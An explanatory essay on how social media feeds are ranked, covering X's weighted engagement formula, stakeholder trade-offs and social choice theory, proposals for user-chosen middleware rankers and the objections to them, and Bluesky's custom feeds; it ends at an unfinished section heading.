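# Middleware and user-chosen ranking algorithms as an alternative to stakeholder aggregation

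## How a feed is ranked and whose interests it weighs

A social media feed is the list of posts a person sees on opening an app such as X, Facebook or Bluesky. Far more posts exist than anyone could read, so an algorithm called a ranker selects some and puts them in order. On most large platforms, the company that owns the app also writes the ranker, and the same formula produces a different feed for each person.

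The order of posts in a feed affects more people than the user reading it. Authors want readers, and the company wants users to return. Advertisers want attention, preferably beside posts that won't hurt their reputation. These interests conflict, and the platform normally settles the conflicts with a single formula. Some researchers and developers propose that each user choose a ranker instead, quite possibly one written outside the company. Whether this would remove the need to weigh people's interests against each other depends on where in a ranker the weighing happens.

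### From a pool of posts to a list

Most commercial recommender systems, which pick items such as songs, products or posts for people, share a basic design. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes this design based on the practice of large companies. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Billions of items can remain, so a fast, rough step retrieves a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. The ranker scores each candidate and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Many systems then compare these items with each other and reorder them so that the list doesn't all come from one source or focus on one topic.

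X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in much detail, so its "For You" feed is a convenient example. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post through the version X released in 2025. Each time someone opens the feed, the system gathers about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the person follows. The rest come from accounts the person doesn't follow, through about 35 sources that match posts to the person's interests and past interactions. Filters remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen and anything older than 48 hours.

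A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the reader is to like each post, reply to it, repost it and so on. The 2025 code had 15 such predictions. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August 2026 code, that release has about sixty, including negative reactions such as muting the author or reporting the post. These reactions are usually called engagement, which Stray and colleagues define as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Engagement correlates only loosely with that value.

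Next the ranker turns the predictions into one number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight X gives that reaction. According to the trade outlet Social Media Today, the weights X published in August 2026 included 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like, −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

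Suppose the model gives a post a 10% chance of a like from some reader, a 2% chance of a reply and a 1-in-2,000 chance of a report. The like contributes 0.05, the reply 0.10 and the report −0.117, for a total of 0.033. Without the risk of a report, the post would have scored 0.15. A report has 468 times the weight of a like, but the weights apply to predicted probabilities for one reader, not to counts of what other people have done, so one actual report does not cancel 468 likes. Because reports are rare, their weight has to be large for the predicted risk to affect the score much.

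These numbers change. A reply counted for 13.5 in the 2023 code, according to Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). By December 2026, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from about 43 in August to almost 56, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Peter Mick, a user who reads each release. Platforms often make such changes, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out after the 2023 release.

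*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes how the August 2026 code adjusts posts' scores after summing them. An author's second post in the same feed keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep at least 25%. Posts from strangers lose 25% of their score. The system can also lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. It then checks whether the reader may see each of the top 50 posts, and shows 35. The software that inserts advertisements may still move ordinary posts so that each advertisement sits beside something safe for the brand.

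### Whose interests a ranking affects

A feed may boost small authors or reorder posts for the sake of advertisements, and neither change is mainly for the reader. In the literature, a stakeholder is anyone whose interests a ranking affects. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) sorts stakeholders by their relation to the system. On a social media feed, readers are the consumers, authors are the providers, and the platform has goals, such as revenue, that readers and authors may not share. Other stakeholders depend on a provider's reach without posting anything, as a songwriter depends on the singer whose recording a music service recommends. Some are affected by what readers do afterwards, such as children who get the books a system recommends to their teachers. Third parties who never use the system can also have a stake in it, such as an agency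 that enforces anti-discrimination law.

Burke and colleagues observe that taking several of these groups into account is standard practice in the industry, but that companies seldom like to talk about it. They cite Spotify as a rare exception because it discloses, low down on a page about recommendations, that the cost of content or its potential to make money may influence what listeners are recommended.

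On X, the conflict was written into the code. The blue checkmark once marked accounts that Twitter had verified as authentic and notable, but X began selling it as part of a subscription. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors who had the checkmark by 4 for readers who followed them and by 2 for readers who didn't. If a reader followed two authors and only one paid, the paying author's post needed an original score of only 0.13 to rank above the other's post at 0.50, since 4 × 0.13 is 0.52. This benefited X by giving people a reason to subscribe, and it gave subscribers more reach. It hurt authors who didn't pay, whose posts could be pushed down, and readers, who could be shown a post that the model had rated much less likely to interest them. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers. The checkmark is still an input to the prediction model, but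 the released files don't show its effect.

### What the weights decide

The conflict between a platform and its readers is usually harder to see, because people tend to react to things they like. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a list of posts with the newest first. Overall, readers rated the tweets from the engagement-based ranking slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the answers typically vary). But they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological list. The engagement-based ranking also favoured tweets that were more hostile toward political opponents.

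A platform can add other factors to the score. Stray and colleagues mention source credibility and surveys. Facebook, for example, has asked people whether particular posts were worth their time, and a model can learn to predict the answers of people who weren't asked. Let "quality" stand for such a prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1, and put engagement on the same scale. Three invented posts show how the weights affect the ranking.

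| Post | Engagement | Quality | Score at 0.7 / 0.3 | Score at 0.3 / 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an angry remark about a politician | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| B, a friend's holiday picture | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| C, a careful explanation of a new law | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

With a weight of 0.7 on engagement and 0.3 on quality, the order is A, B, C. Swapping the weights reverses the order to C, B, A, even though the posts and the predictions about the reader are unchanged. At equal weights all three posts tie at 0.55, so any order comes entirely from the weights.

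One can also read the weights as an exchange rate between engagement and quality. With weights of 0.7 on engagement and 0.3 on quality, a post that falls 0.1 short of a rival on engagement needs about 0.23 more quality to catch up. With the weights reversed, it needs about 0.04. If engagement brings in the advertising money and quality tracks what readers say on reflection, whoever sets the weights decides how much of the readers' interest the company may trade for its own. The people who posted A and C also have a stake in that decision. Li and Gao distinguish predicting reactions, which is forecasting, from setting their worth, which is "a judgment made by the platform". Better forecasts would make the numbers in the table more accurate but would not settle the choice between the last two columns.

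The form of the ranking formula involves such a judgment too, as the weights do. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranker in a simulation based on tweets about the 2024 US election and measured how much exposure low-credibility sources received. Changing the weights did little to reduce these sources' advantage and sometimes increased it. Li and Gao attribute this to adding the reactions together, which lets any reaction make up for any other, so a post expected to get many quick likes can rank well without replies. A rule that held a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes reduced the advantage considerably. This is a simulation of one platform's old code, but the general point about the formula's form seems right.

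In practice, employees make these choices. Stray and colleagues describe a typical case in which a team wants more political diversity in a news feed. The team picks a way to measure diversity, tries the change on a small group of users and finds, say, that engagement drops. Employees then negotiate over whether the added diversity is worth the lost engagement. If the change goes ahead, the team may limit how much later changes can reduce diversity. Product teams usually choose the measures, though some companies have involved outsiders.

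### Combining preferences into one decision

The negotiators in that meeting are doing what economists and philosophers call aggregation, combining the conflicting preferences of several people into one decision that binds them all.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes a case in which a personalised feed would involve no trade-offs between people's interests. In this case, the recommender knows everyone's tastes perfectly and sends each reader to the best-suited author. If the available posts stay fixed and only the readers count, one reader's match doesn't affect another's.

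Readers' interests stop being independent once authors can change what they make. If the recommender could move an author to a new subject, some readers would gain and others would lose, so it would need a rule for comparing those gains and losses. One such rule is to add up readers' benefits, but it isn't neutral. A change that gives one reader ten units of benefit and takes one unit from each of nine others raises the total, even though it leaves nine of the ten readers worse off. The total also leaves out how authors are affected. Boutilier and colleagues therefore treat the trade-off as a problem in social choice theory, the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one result.

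The theory starts from a preference ordering, which is a person's ranking of the options from best to worst. Ties are allowed, but the ordering has to cover every pair of options and can't run in a circle. Individual orderings that meet these conditions can still combine into a group ranking that doesn't. Suppose a reader, an author and an advertiser have to agree on one order for the three posts above. The reader prefers C to A and A to B. The author, who wrote B, prefers B to C and C to A. The advertiser prefers A to B and B to C. If they vote on each pair, C beats A, A beats B, and B beats C, each by two to one. The majority's preferences run in a circle, so there is no top post.

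One might want a better rule to meet the Pareto condition, which requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ordering does too. A weighted score with positive weights meets it, in the sense that a post with more engagement and more quality than A will beat A at any such weights. A person is decisive over a pair of options if the group's ordering follows that person's preference between them whatever everyone else prefers. If all the weight is on engagement, the party whose interest is engagement becomes decisive over every pair of posts. Amartya Sen later used the idea of decisiveness to show that even small personal liberties can conflict with the Pareto condition.

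The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that when two or more people rank at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of their rankings into a group ranking while meeting three conditions. The group must rank one option above another whenever everyone does, its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no one person's preferences may decide every pair.

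Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a weighted score, because the score uses more than orderings. It uses numbers for how much better one post is than another, and adds different parties' numbers together as though they were in the same unit. But somebody still has to choose the weights by deciding how many points of the company's interest are worth one point of the reader's.

### Letting each reader choose

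Readers could also choose their own rankers instead of sharing one set of weights. One reader might use weights of 0.7 / 0.3 and see A first, while another used 0.3 / 0.7 and saw C first. A third might want the newest posts on top, with no score at all. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) includes a proposal for open-source recommenders that would let people select among audited ranking algorithms, change the settings or program their own, and compare the resulting feeds side by side. A ranker from an outside provider is usually called middleware, a term for third-party software that users select to sit between them and a platform and rank or filter content.

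## The middleware proposal and the argument for leaving ranking to users

People advocated letting outside parties rank platforms' content before "middleware" became the usual word for this. The early proposals differ on how much of a platform's work these outside parties should take on.

### From protocols to middleware

*Protocols, Not Platforms* (2019), an essay by the technology writer Mike Masnick, argues that no single company should control the social network itself. It proposes running social media on a protocol, which is a public set of rules for exchanging messages. Email works this way, so anyone can write an email program, and people with different programs can still write to each other. Many companies and hobbyists could then compete to build the apps, filters and rankers through which people read the same pool of posts. When Masnick announced the essay on the website Techdirt,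 he said that a return to protocols would be the most effective way to create real competition for the big platforms. Masnick (2019) recounted in the magazine Reason that Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, cited the essay that December when he announced Bluesky. At the time, Bluesky was a plan to hire a team to explore rebuilding Twitter as a protocol.

Stephen Wolfram, a scientist and software entrepreneur, wanted to leave the platform companies in place. A US Senate subcommittee asked him in June 2019 whether Congress should require platforms to explain their algorithms. Wolfram (2019), in *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet*, answered that this wouldn't work, because there is no explanation of a machine-learning system's inner workings that a person could follow. He added that the market puts little pressure on platforms over what users see,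 because advertisers pay the platforms and users don't. He proposed two kinds of outside company to supply that pressure.

A "final ranking provider" would take over the last step in producing a feed. The platform would still gather the posts and turn each post and user into a list of numbers, called features, with similar numbers for similar posts and similar users. It would give the provider enough samples to learn what the numbers mean. Each time a user opened the app, the platform would send the features to the provider's program and get back a ranking of the posts. Wolfram suggested running that program on the platform's computers so that private data would stay there. The platform would keep selling ads and pay the provider a commission.

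A user could instead pick a "constraint provider" to impose a condition on the platform's results, for instance that left-leaning and right-leaning items appear in equal numbers on average. Engineers might build that condition into the objective they use to train the platform's model. The platform would still set the weights in the ranking formula, whereas a final ranking provider would take over that job. In both cases Wolfram expected most users to pick a brand they trusted, such as a news organisation or a nonprofit, because few people could specify a ranker in detail.

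According to the Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, the term "middleware" spread through a working group convened at Stanford in January 2020 under the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. In a conference talk transcribed by Hendrix (2021) in *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*, Fukuyama said the group started with antitrust law but changed course after deciding that the biggest problem with Google, Facebook and Twitter was their political power. These companies had become the main channels for political speech and could amplify or silence whomever they liked. Fukuyama wanted a remedy that would work whoever was in charge, including a future Rupert Murdoch.

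In *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021), Fukuyama judged four alternatives to middleware inadequate. Reisman (2021) summarises his reasons in *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media*. If a court broke up Facebook, one of the pieces could quickly grow to the size of the original, because people join the network their friends use. Americans are too polarised to let a government decide what counts as balanced content. Users' data differ too much between platforms to be moved easily. Privacy law is hard to enforce, and the incumbents already hold huge databases.

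The working group therefore proposed middleware, which it described as "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". It did not settle how much the layer should do. A middleware company might replace Facebook's whole interface, or it might only label posts, much as the browser add-on NewsGuard rates the credibility of news sites. By July 2021, when he replied to critics in *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama thought that only the lighter version was politically feasible. That is a large retreat if the aim is to change who ranks posts, because labels leave the platform's ranking algorithm unchanged, and the platform would still decide how much of its readers' interest to sacrifice for its own.

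After a symposium in April 2024, Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) returned to the more ambitious version in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, with Fukuyama among the contributors. They describe middleware as an agent that acts for the user, and want users to be able to combine several providers. One might rank the feed while another hid harassment and a third showed which self-described doctors a medical board had certified. A user could subscribe to a feed from the New York Times, Fox News or a local church without knowing how its ranker worked. Hogg and colleagues hope this would reduce the platforms' power and also weaken the incentive to post clickbait, since authors would no longer all be competing to rank well under one formula.

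### What counts as middleware

Middleware has to come from someone other than the platform, and the user has to select it. A moderation tool that a platform buys from a contractor doesn't qualify, because the platform selects it. Hogg and colleagues also require openness, meaning that outside providers can join without undue restrictions.

A platform's settings for its own ranker fail the first of these tests. The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* notes that X offers a "Following" feed next to "For You". In late 2024, Hogg and colleagues wrote that platforms offering any choice typically had two such feeds, one showing the newest posts first and one ranked by the company. Users had little control beyond choosing whom to follow and rejecting particular posts or accounts. Facebook and Instagram were meanwhile filling more of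 the feed with posts from accounts people didn't follow. Bluesky was growing fast at the time, and Meta had just announced that Threads, its rival to X, would let users create feeds.

A good set of controls can give users much of what middleware would, but the company still decides which controls exist and what they do, just as X sets the penalty for a predicted "not interested". Hogg and colleagues consider the argument that platforms could avoid the complications of middleware by offering better controls themselves. They reply that even global companies have struggled to serve so many different communities, and that platforms have not supported user tools consistently. Twitter once let people export lists of blocked accounts to share with others, but later stopped.

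A person can also get a new ranker by moving to another platform, but then they lose touch with everyone who stays on the old one. Middleware lets users change the ranker and keep the network. This separation is central to Wolfram's proposal. He argued that a social network is useful because everyone is on it, but that this is no reason for everyone to have the same ranker.

Federated networks such as Mastodon are another arrangement, in which many independently run servers exchange posts. Each server's owner sets its moderation rules and can block servers whose content the owner finds objectionable, so members no longer see posts from them. The owner's decisions bind every member, so this is still aggregation, but within smaller groups. Aggregation is probably easier there than on Facebook because people can join a server whose rules they already like. Middleware can also run on top of a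 federated network, so each member of a server could use a different ranker.

### Six premises

Masnick, Wolfram and Fukuyama were after free speech, competition and less concentrated power. Whether user choice could also replace the weighing of people's interests against each other is a further question, and a person who thinks it could has to defend something like these six premises:

1. People can build rankers that rival the platform's and keep them running.
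2. Platforms let these rankers in, or the law makes them do so.
3. People use the choice.
4. The rankers people choose reflect what they endorse.
5. A person's choice of ranker mainly affects that person.
6. Little has to be decided for everyone.

Unless rival rankers exist, have access to the platform and are used, most people will stay on the default feed, and the company will go on settling their conflicts with its own formula. People who choose rankers they would reject on reflection have made a real choice, but it may not serve them. If one person's ranker has large effects on others, or if many rules must apply to everyone, somebody must still weigh people's interests, however freely they choose.

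Fukuyama's own argument requires less than this, because dividing control over political speech among many providers is enough to keep it from one owner, even if some providers use it badly. In Hendrix's transcript, he says he would expect a provider to appear that amplified everything Donald Trump said, and that middleware would reinforce existing filter bubbles. He accepts this because he doesn't think public policy should try to eliminate lawful speech. Unlike someone who wants to do without aggregation, he can therefore concede much of the fifth premise and keep his conclusion.

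Wolfram answers the worry about bubbles differently, arguing that people who picked a narrow feed would at least know they had picked it, as they do with a television channel. This supports the premise about endorsement, but it doesn't help other people whom the choice affects.

### When individual choices add up

A short derivation shows why the effects on others matter so much. Suppose that *n* people each use one ranker from a set *R*. Write rᵢ for the ranker that person *i* uses and uᵢ(rᵢ) for how well person *i* fares with it. This notation already contains the crucial assumption, which is that a person's welfare depends on that person's own ranker and on nobody else's. It follows that

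max [u₁(r₁) + … + uₙ(rₙ)] = max u₁(r₁) + … + max uₙ(rₙ)

The left side is the largest total someone can reach by picking everyone's rankers together. The right side adds up what each person gets from the ranker that is best for them. The left side can't be larger, because nobody can do better than their own maximum, and it can't be smaller, because everyone can use their best ranker at the same time.

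Suppose two readers, Ana and Ben, can each use one of two rankers. Ranker E puts most of its weight on engagement, and ranker Q puts most on quality. Ana's welfare is 10 with E and 4 with Q, and Ben's is 3 with E and 8 with Q. If both must use the same ranker, E gives the higher total welfare, 13 to 12. But if Ben's welfare counts double, Q is better by 20 to 16, so someone has to decide how much each reader counts. If Ana uses E and Ben uses Q, the total is 18 with equal weights. This arrangement is best whatever positive weights the two readers get, because each has the ranker that is better for them, so nobody needs to weigh one reader's gains against the other's losses.

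Now suppose that Ana's use of E lowers Ben's welfare by 7, perhaps because authors write angrier posts to reach readers like her and some of them attack him. If both still choose for themselves, Ana gets 10 and Ben gets 8 − 7 = 1, for a total of 11. If Ana used Q instead, she would get 4 and Ben would get 8, for a total of 12, so free choice no longer gives the highest total. The weights matter again because Ana's best outcome and Ben's can't both happen. If her welfare counts one and a half times as much as his, the weighted total is higher when she uses E.

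If Ana's ranker makes Ben worse off by 5 instead of 7, free choice gives a total of 13, which is higher than the alternative's total. But somebody could still reasonably ask why Ben should bear that loss. So if a choice affects *mainly* the chooser, free choice may well maximise the total, but some conflict between people remains.

The equation depends on all six premises. The premises about building rankers and getting access for them ensure that the set *R* contains good options. The premises about use and endorsement ensure that people end up with the ranker that is best for them. The premise about effects allows each person's welfare to depend on a single ranker, and the premise that little has to be decided for everyone keeps common rules from linking people's choices.

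The equation also leaves out authors. An author's reach depends on other people's rankers, and the author can't change it by choosing a different ranker for their own feed. The derivation therefore works only if we count people's interests as readers and no others. *R* may also depend on what other people choose, because a ranker costs money to run and the one that suits Ben may exist only if enough other readers want it.

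### Objections to the proposal

The *Journal of Democracy* published four responses to Fukuyama in July 2021. The friendliest was Daphne Keller's *The Future of Platform Power* (2021). Keller, a lawyer at Stanford who had worked for Google, liked middleware partly because it is compatible with the First Amendment, which prevents Congress from forcing platforms to remove many kinds of false speech or to spread particular messages. But she listed four problems to solve before middleware could work.

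Keller called herself a cautious optimist about technical feasibility. Hogg and colleagues later wrote that users post perhaps 500 million items a day on X, and that a full replacement for its ranker would have to choose among at least the recent ones in a fraction of a second. A small company can't do that alone, but a few large services could index all the posts and supply them to many small rankers, which is roughly how Bluesky works. Providers could also run their software on the platform's servers, as Wolfram suggested, but the platform would then have to become something like a cloud-computing company, and it probably wouldn't do so without payment or a legal duty.

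The easiest method is to reorder or trim each batch of posts on its way from the platform to the user's app. A provider that does this mostly works with posts the platform has already picked, which on X means 35 at a time. In 2021, Fukuyama said nobody knew whether small providers could use AI to filter the mass of content. Language models have since become much cheaper and better, which makes it easier to judge posts, but a provider still has to get access to the posts.

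Keller's next concern was that middleware wouldn't appear on a large enough scale without a profit motive. Fukuyama's group wanted regulation that would force platforms to share some of their advertising revenue. Nathalie Maréchal, then at the watchdog Ranking Digital Rights, objected that this would preserve the old incentive. Middleware, she wrote, "merely displaces the perverse incentives" of the platforms' business model (Maréchal 2021). According to Reisman's summary, she also doubted that users would pay, and expected providers funded by governments or foundations to reflect those funders' priorities.

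Hogg and colleagues concede part of this, writing that if providers compete for attention, the winners may be those with the most addictive features and the highest revenue per customer. They list alternatives such as subscriptions, donations and cooperatives. One of their examples, the anti-harassment tool Block Party, offered free and paid versions until it lost access to X's data. Maréchal's objection seems right about any provider funded by advertising, since it would have to trade readers' interests against advertisers' as the platform does. But a dissatisfied reader could leave the provider and still keep their friends on the platform.

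Keller didn't expect small providers to match Facebook, which employed tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages. They could share some of the work, such as translating the lyrics when a risqué Brazilian song goes viral. But Keller warned that if providers also shared judgments about what was acceptable, users might end up with the uniform rules that middleware was supposed to replace.

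She also cited the Internet Content Rating Association as a precedent. The association, which failed in the early 2000s, planned to let people filter the web with lists from curators they trusted. A user might block the sites on a list from her church, or block most sexual content but allow health information that Planned Parenthood recommended. No outside curators came forward. The work was hard and thankless, and the association gave curators no way to earn money from it.

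Fukuyama's answer was to leave the expensive part of moderation to the platforms, which would keep removing pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement while middleware dealt with political content. This makes the first premise easier to believe but the sixth harder, because a platform that moderates all nonpolitical content makes many decisions for everyone. It would presumably also have a say in what counts as political, which Fukuyama admits is a fraught question now that even sports and mask-wearing are politicised.

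Maréchal would divide the work differently. In Hendrix's transcript, she says competing companies could manage ranking, which software mostly does, but moderation takes so much specialised labour that a few large organisations might do it better under close oversight. Keller replied that the two are becoming hard to tell apart and that a useful provider would probably want to do both. Both have a point, since ranking a post ten-thousandth in effect removes it but doesn't require staff who understand, for example, Kurdish slang.

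Keller observed that users can hand over their own data to middleware providers, but not what friends have shared with them in confidence. Fukuyama would keep such posts from providers, but Keller thought this would leave the providers unable to compete with Facebook's own ranker.

The remaining critics thought Fukuyama had picked the wrong target. Ghosh and Srinivasan (2021) wanted privacy, transparency and competition rules for the whole business, and Maréchal wanted privacy law that would push advertisers back to matching ads to the content of a page instead of to the person reading it. Fukuyama agreed that a privacy law was desirable but doubted it would reduce the platforms' power to amplify or suppress political messages. Limits on collecting new data might protect companies that already had plenty. Maréchal's reform also might not change ranking much, because a platform that sells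 ads of any kind earns more when people stay longer.

Faris and Donovan (2021), both then at Harvard, supported giving users more control but thought Fukuyama had defined the problem too narrowly. According to Hendrix's transcript of their session at the October conference, Robert Faris questioned whether platforms should be neutral. He asked whether people would have been happier in autumn 2020 with middleware that let the claim of a stolen election circulate freely, and said he would not see that as an improvement. Joan Donovan feared that middleware would create another industry dependent on the platforms and their data.

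Fukuyama replied that he took the threat from such content seriously, but that neither governments nor companies could legitimately suppress lawful speech. He thought policy should target large platforms' power to spread such content artificially. According to Hendrix's transcript, Keller told the conference that she understood why platforms' safety teams didn't want their work against disinformation split among many providers. She still sided with Fukuyama. If a company is strong enough to enforce speech rules that a government can't, she argued, anyone able to put pressure on the company can use that power, as China did when it got Apple to remove the New York Times app from its Chinese store.

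## How custom feeds work on Bluesky and who runs them

Bluesky introduced custom feeds in 2023. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302 of these feeds and counted 41,955 people who had made them. The Internet Content Rating Association, by contrast, had hoped for outside curators but attracted none. Zhou, Wang and Zhang regard Bluesky's feeds as the first large-scale case of middleware for ranking, which makes Bluesky the best place to test the first premise, that people can build rankers that rival the platform's and keep them running.

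### What happens when someone opens a feed

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, an open set of rules for storing and exchanging posts. A custom feed is a program on somebody's server that takes one kind of request and returns a list. AT Protocol's *Write a Custom Feed*, a tutorial for developers, gives the sequence, and Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, fill in details from a feed they run:

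1. The user taps the feed's tab in the app, which asks Bluesky's servers for the feed.
2. Bluesky looks up the feed's public record to find the address of the operator's server.
3. Bluesky sends that server a request with a token that identifies the user and the number of posts it wants, typically 10 or 30.
4. The operator's server returns an ordered list of post addresses, without any text or pictures.
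5. Bluesky fetches the posts themselves, along with authors' names and the number of likes, and the app displays them.

When the user scrolls past the last post, Bluesky asks for the next page. To the user, all this looks like switching between tabs.

The operator's server gets candidate posts from the firehose, a public stream of almost everything people do on the network, such as posting, liking and following. The server in the tutorial's example keeps a list of posts containing the word "alf". A more ambitious operator can save every post and like.

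This arrangement removes much of the technical difficulty that worried Keller. A Bluesky feed operator can return any public post, from anyone, in any order, whereas an add-on that reorders X's feed is limited to posts X has already picked. Bluesky still does the expensive work of storing pictures and serving pages. It also handles deletions and moderation after the operator's server responds, so users may see fewer posts than the operator sent.

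### What an operator can see

From each request, the operator learns who opened the feed and when, and can record which posts the server sent back. The operator can then use the firehose to see which of those posts the person liked or reposted. Adam Wiggins, a programmer who built a feed for himself, trains his ranker on both sets of data. He uses posts that his server sent and he ignored as examples of what not to show.

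An operator can't see how long someone paused on a post, or be sure that anyone looked at it. Bluesky sometimes loads a feed in advance, so Greenwood and Garg warn that their usage figures may be too high. Until October 2025, operators also couldn't tell whether a person had liked a post inside the operator's feed or somewhere else in the app. Bluesky then began sending operators private records of what people do with posts while using their feeds.

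It is unclear how far this closes the gap with Discover, Bluesky's own personalised feed. One operator told Zhou and colleagues that Bluesky now sends the same fine-grained data it uses for Discover. A developer of a feed-building tool said Discover could collect clicks and views that outsiders couldn't. The two may have described different periods, since Zhou and colleagues recruited people in April and again in October 2025. Zhou and colleagues still treat Discover's data as an advantage that outsiders can't match by writing a better ranker.

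The same developer would have preferred that nobody collect this data, and feared that someone would eventually use it for personalised ads. Keller's privacy problem concerned posts that friends had shared in confidence, and it mostly disappears when the posts are public. But a ranker that competes with Discover needs data on how people behave, and on Bluesky that data goes to a stranger who runs the feed's server, which is a real drawback of letting outsiders rank posts. Greenwood and Garg, researchers at Cornell Tech, show a notice about data collection on a user's first five visits and let people opt out without losing the feed. They added the notice several months after the launch.

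### Keyword feeds, For You, Paper Skygest and MySky

Bluesky's custom feeds range from a list of search terms to something close to a commercial recommender.

| Ranker | Posts it can show | What a reader can do to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword feed | Posts with chosen words or tags, or from chosen accounts | Usually nothing, except ask the operator |
| For You | Posts liked by people with similar likes | Like different posts |
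| Paper Skygest | Posts about research by accounts the reader follows | Follow different accounts |
| MySky | A mixture from followed accounts, familiar topics and the whole network | Adjust the sources and the ranking weights |

Most custom feeds are keyword feeds, which collect every post that matches a regular expression (a text-search pattern) written by the operator. Few people do this from scratch. SkyFeed, a tool by a German developer known as redsolver, lets users build feeds from such patterns or from lists of accounts, according to AT Protocol's profile of the tool. It hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024, according to earlier research that Zhou and colleagues cite. Its competitor Graze has a visual editor and offers machine-learning models for ranking. Graze reports hosting 6,500 feeds in *Custom Feed Builder for Bluesky*.

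Keywords identify a post's topic only roughly. In *Building a Custom Bluesky Feed, Part 3*, the hobbyist Cuducos (2026) says that the first version of a triathlon feed contained only occasional triathlon posts. Labelling examples by hand and training a classifier on them improved it a lot. The posts were still in chronological order, and the newest post on a niche subject is often not worth reading, so Cuducos changed the ordering too. Other operators drop keywords and include only accounts they have checked, such as established news organisations.

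The For You feed (not X's feed of the same name) needs no keywords. Its operator, who goes by Spacecowboy, explains in *Serving the For You Feed* that it finds people who liked the same posts as you and shows what else they have liked recently. If you and a stranger both liked the same two posts about sourdough, the stranger's latest likes become candidates for your feed, whatever they are about. The program saves 90 days of likes and reposts from the firehose and runs on a gaming PC in Spacecowboy's living room.

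Spacecowboy also runs experiments, as platforms do. In one that lasted more than a month, readers who got a new version of the ranker pressed "show more like this" 5.7% more often and "show less like this" 5.2% less often than readers who got the old one. Both groups pressed "show less" about four times as often as "show more", although this may only mean that annoyed readers are more likely to press a button.

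Paper Skygest shows only posts about academic papers from accounts the reader follows, newest first. A post qualifies if it links to a journal or preprint site, or if it contains at least three keywords typical of announcements of new research. Looking up whom a reader follows and finding those accounts' posts usually takes more than six seconds, which is too long to keep a reader waiting. The server therefore prepares each reader's list in advance, refreshes it about every 20 minutes, and sends the stored copy when Bluesky requests it.

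Greenwood and Garg found that among 796 users who were already liking some posts about research, the share of likes that went to such posts rose by 3.5 percentage points between the week before they first opened Paper Skygest and the week after. Some of them may have started using the feed because they were already becoming more interested in research. The order of posts also mattered, even though the feed sorts them by time and not by a prediction of what readers will like. Readers were four times as likely to like a post that had appeared first in the feed as one that had never appeared above fifth place. Greenwood and Garg note that some people may open the feed just after a friend has posted, which would exaggerate the difference.

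MySky, formerly GreenEarth, comes closest to a platform's ranker. Its builders include Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, whose research on recommender systems and middleware is discussed above. Their September 2026 article, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, describes a settings panel that displays every stage of the ranking and shows its sliders. In the settings pictured, 30% of candidate posts come from accounts the reader follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the reader has liked before and 25% from posts popular across the network. Raising one share lowers the others.

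The ranker then scores each candidate twice. One score predicts engagement. The other rates how constructive the post is, for instance whether it offers reasoned argument, personal experience or a genuine attempt to communicate across differences. By default the two count equally:

score = 0.5 × engagement + 0.5 × constructiveness

Other settings adjust the amount of politics and penalise repeated authors and topics. The team regards ranking for constructiveness as a form of bridging, which means favouring posts that appeal to opposed groups. AT Protocol's *MySky* cites the team's own earlier experiment as evidence that this reduces hostility between political camps.

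MySky's default matches the case in the earlier table where the three invented posts tied at 0.55, except that it uses constructiveness instead of quality. The company would break that tie on X, but MySky readers can break it themselves by moving a slider. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows how each post got its position. Someone still had to decide that the sliders start in the middle and that "constructive" includes personal experience. Stray and DiResta acknowledge that "there is no value-free algorithm".

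As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, For You became the most-liked custom feed on Bluesky. They see this as a sign that an open system can end up reproducing the personalised feeds of the old platforms. That seems a little harsh, because although For You uses a familiar technique, the person who runs it sells nothing and gains nothing from keeping readers in the app longer. If people like personalised feeds, a personalised feed from someone other than the platform is what the first premise led us to expect. But For You's popularity doesn't show that it predicts readers' tastes better than Bluesky's own Discover feed, and many of the operators Zhou and colleagues interviewed were frustrated that their own feeds would never perform as well.

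### Attie

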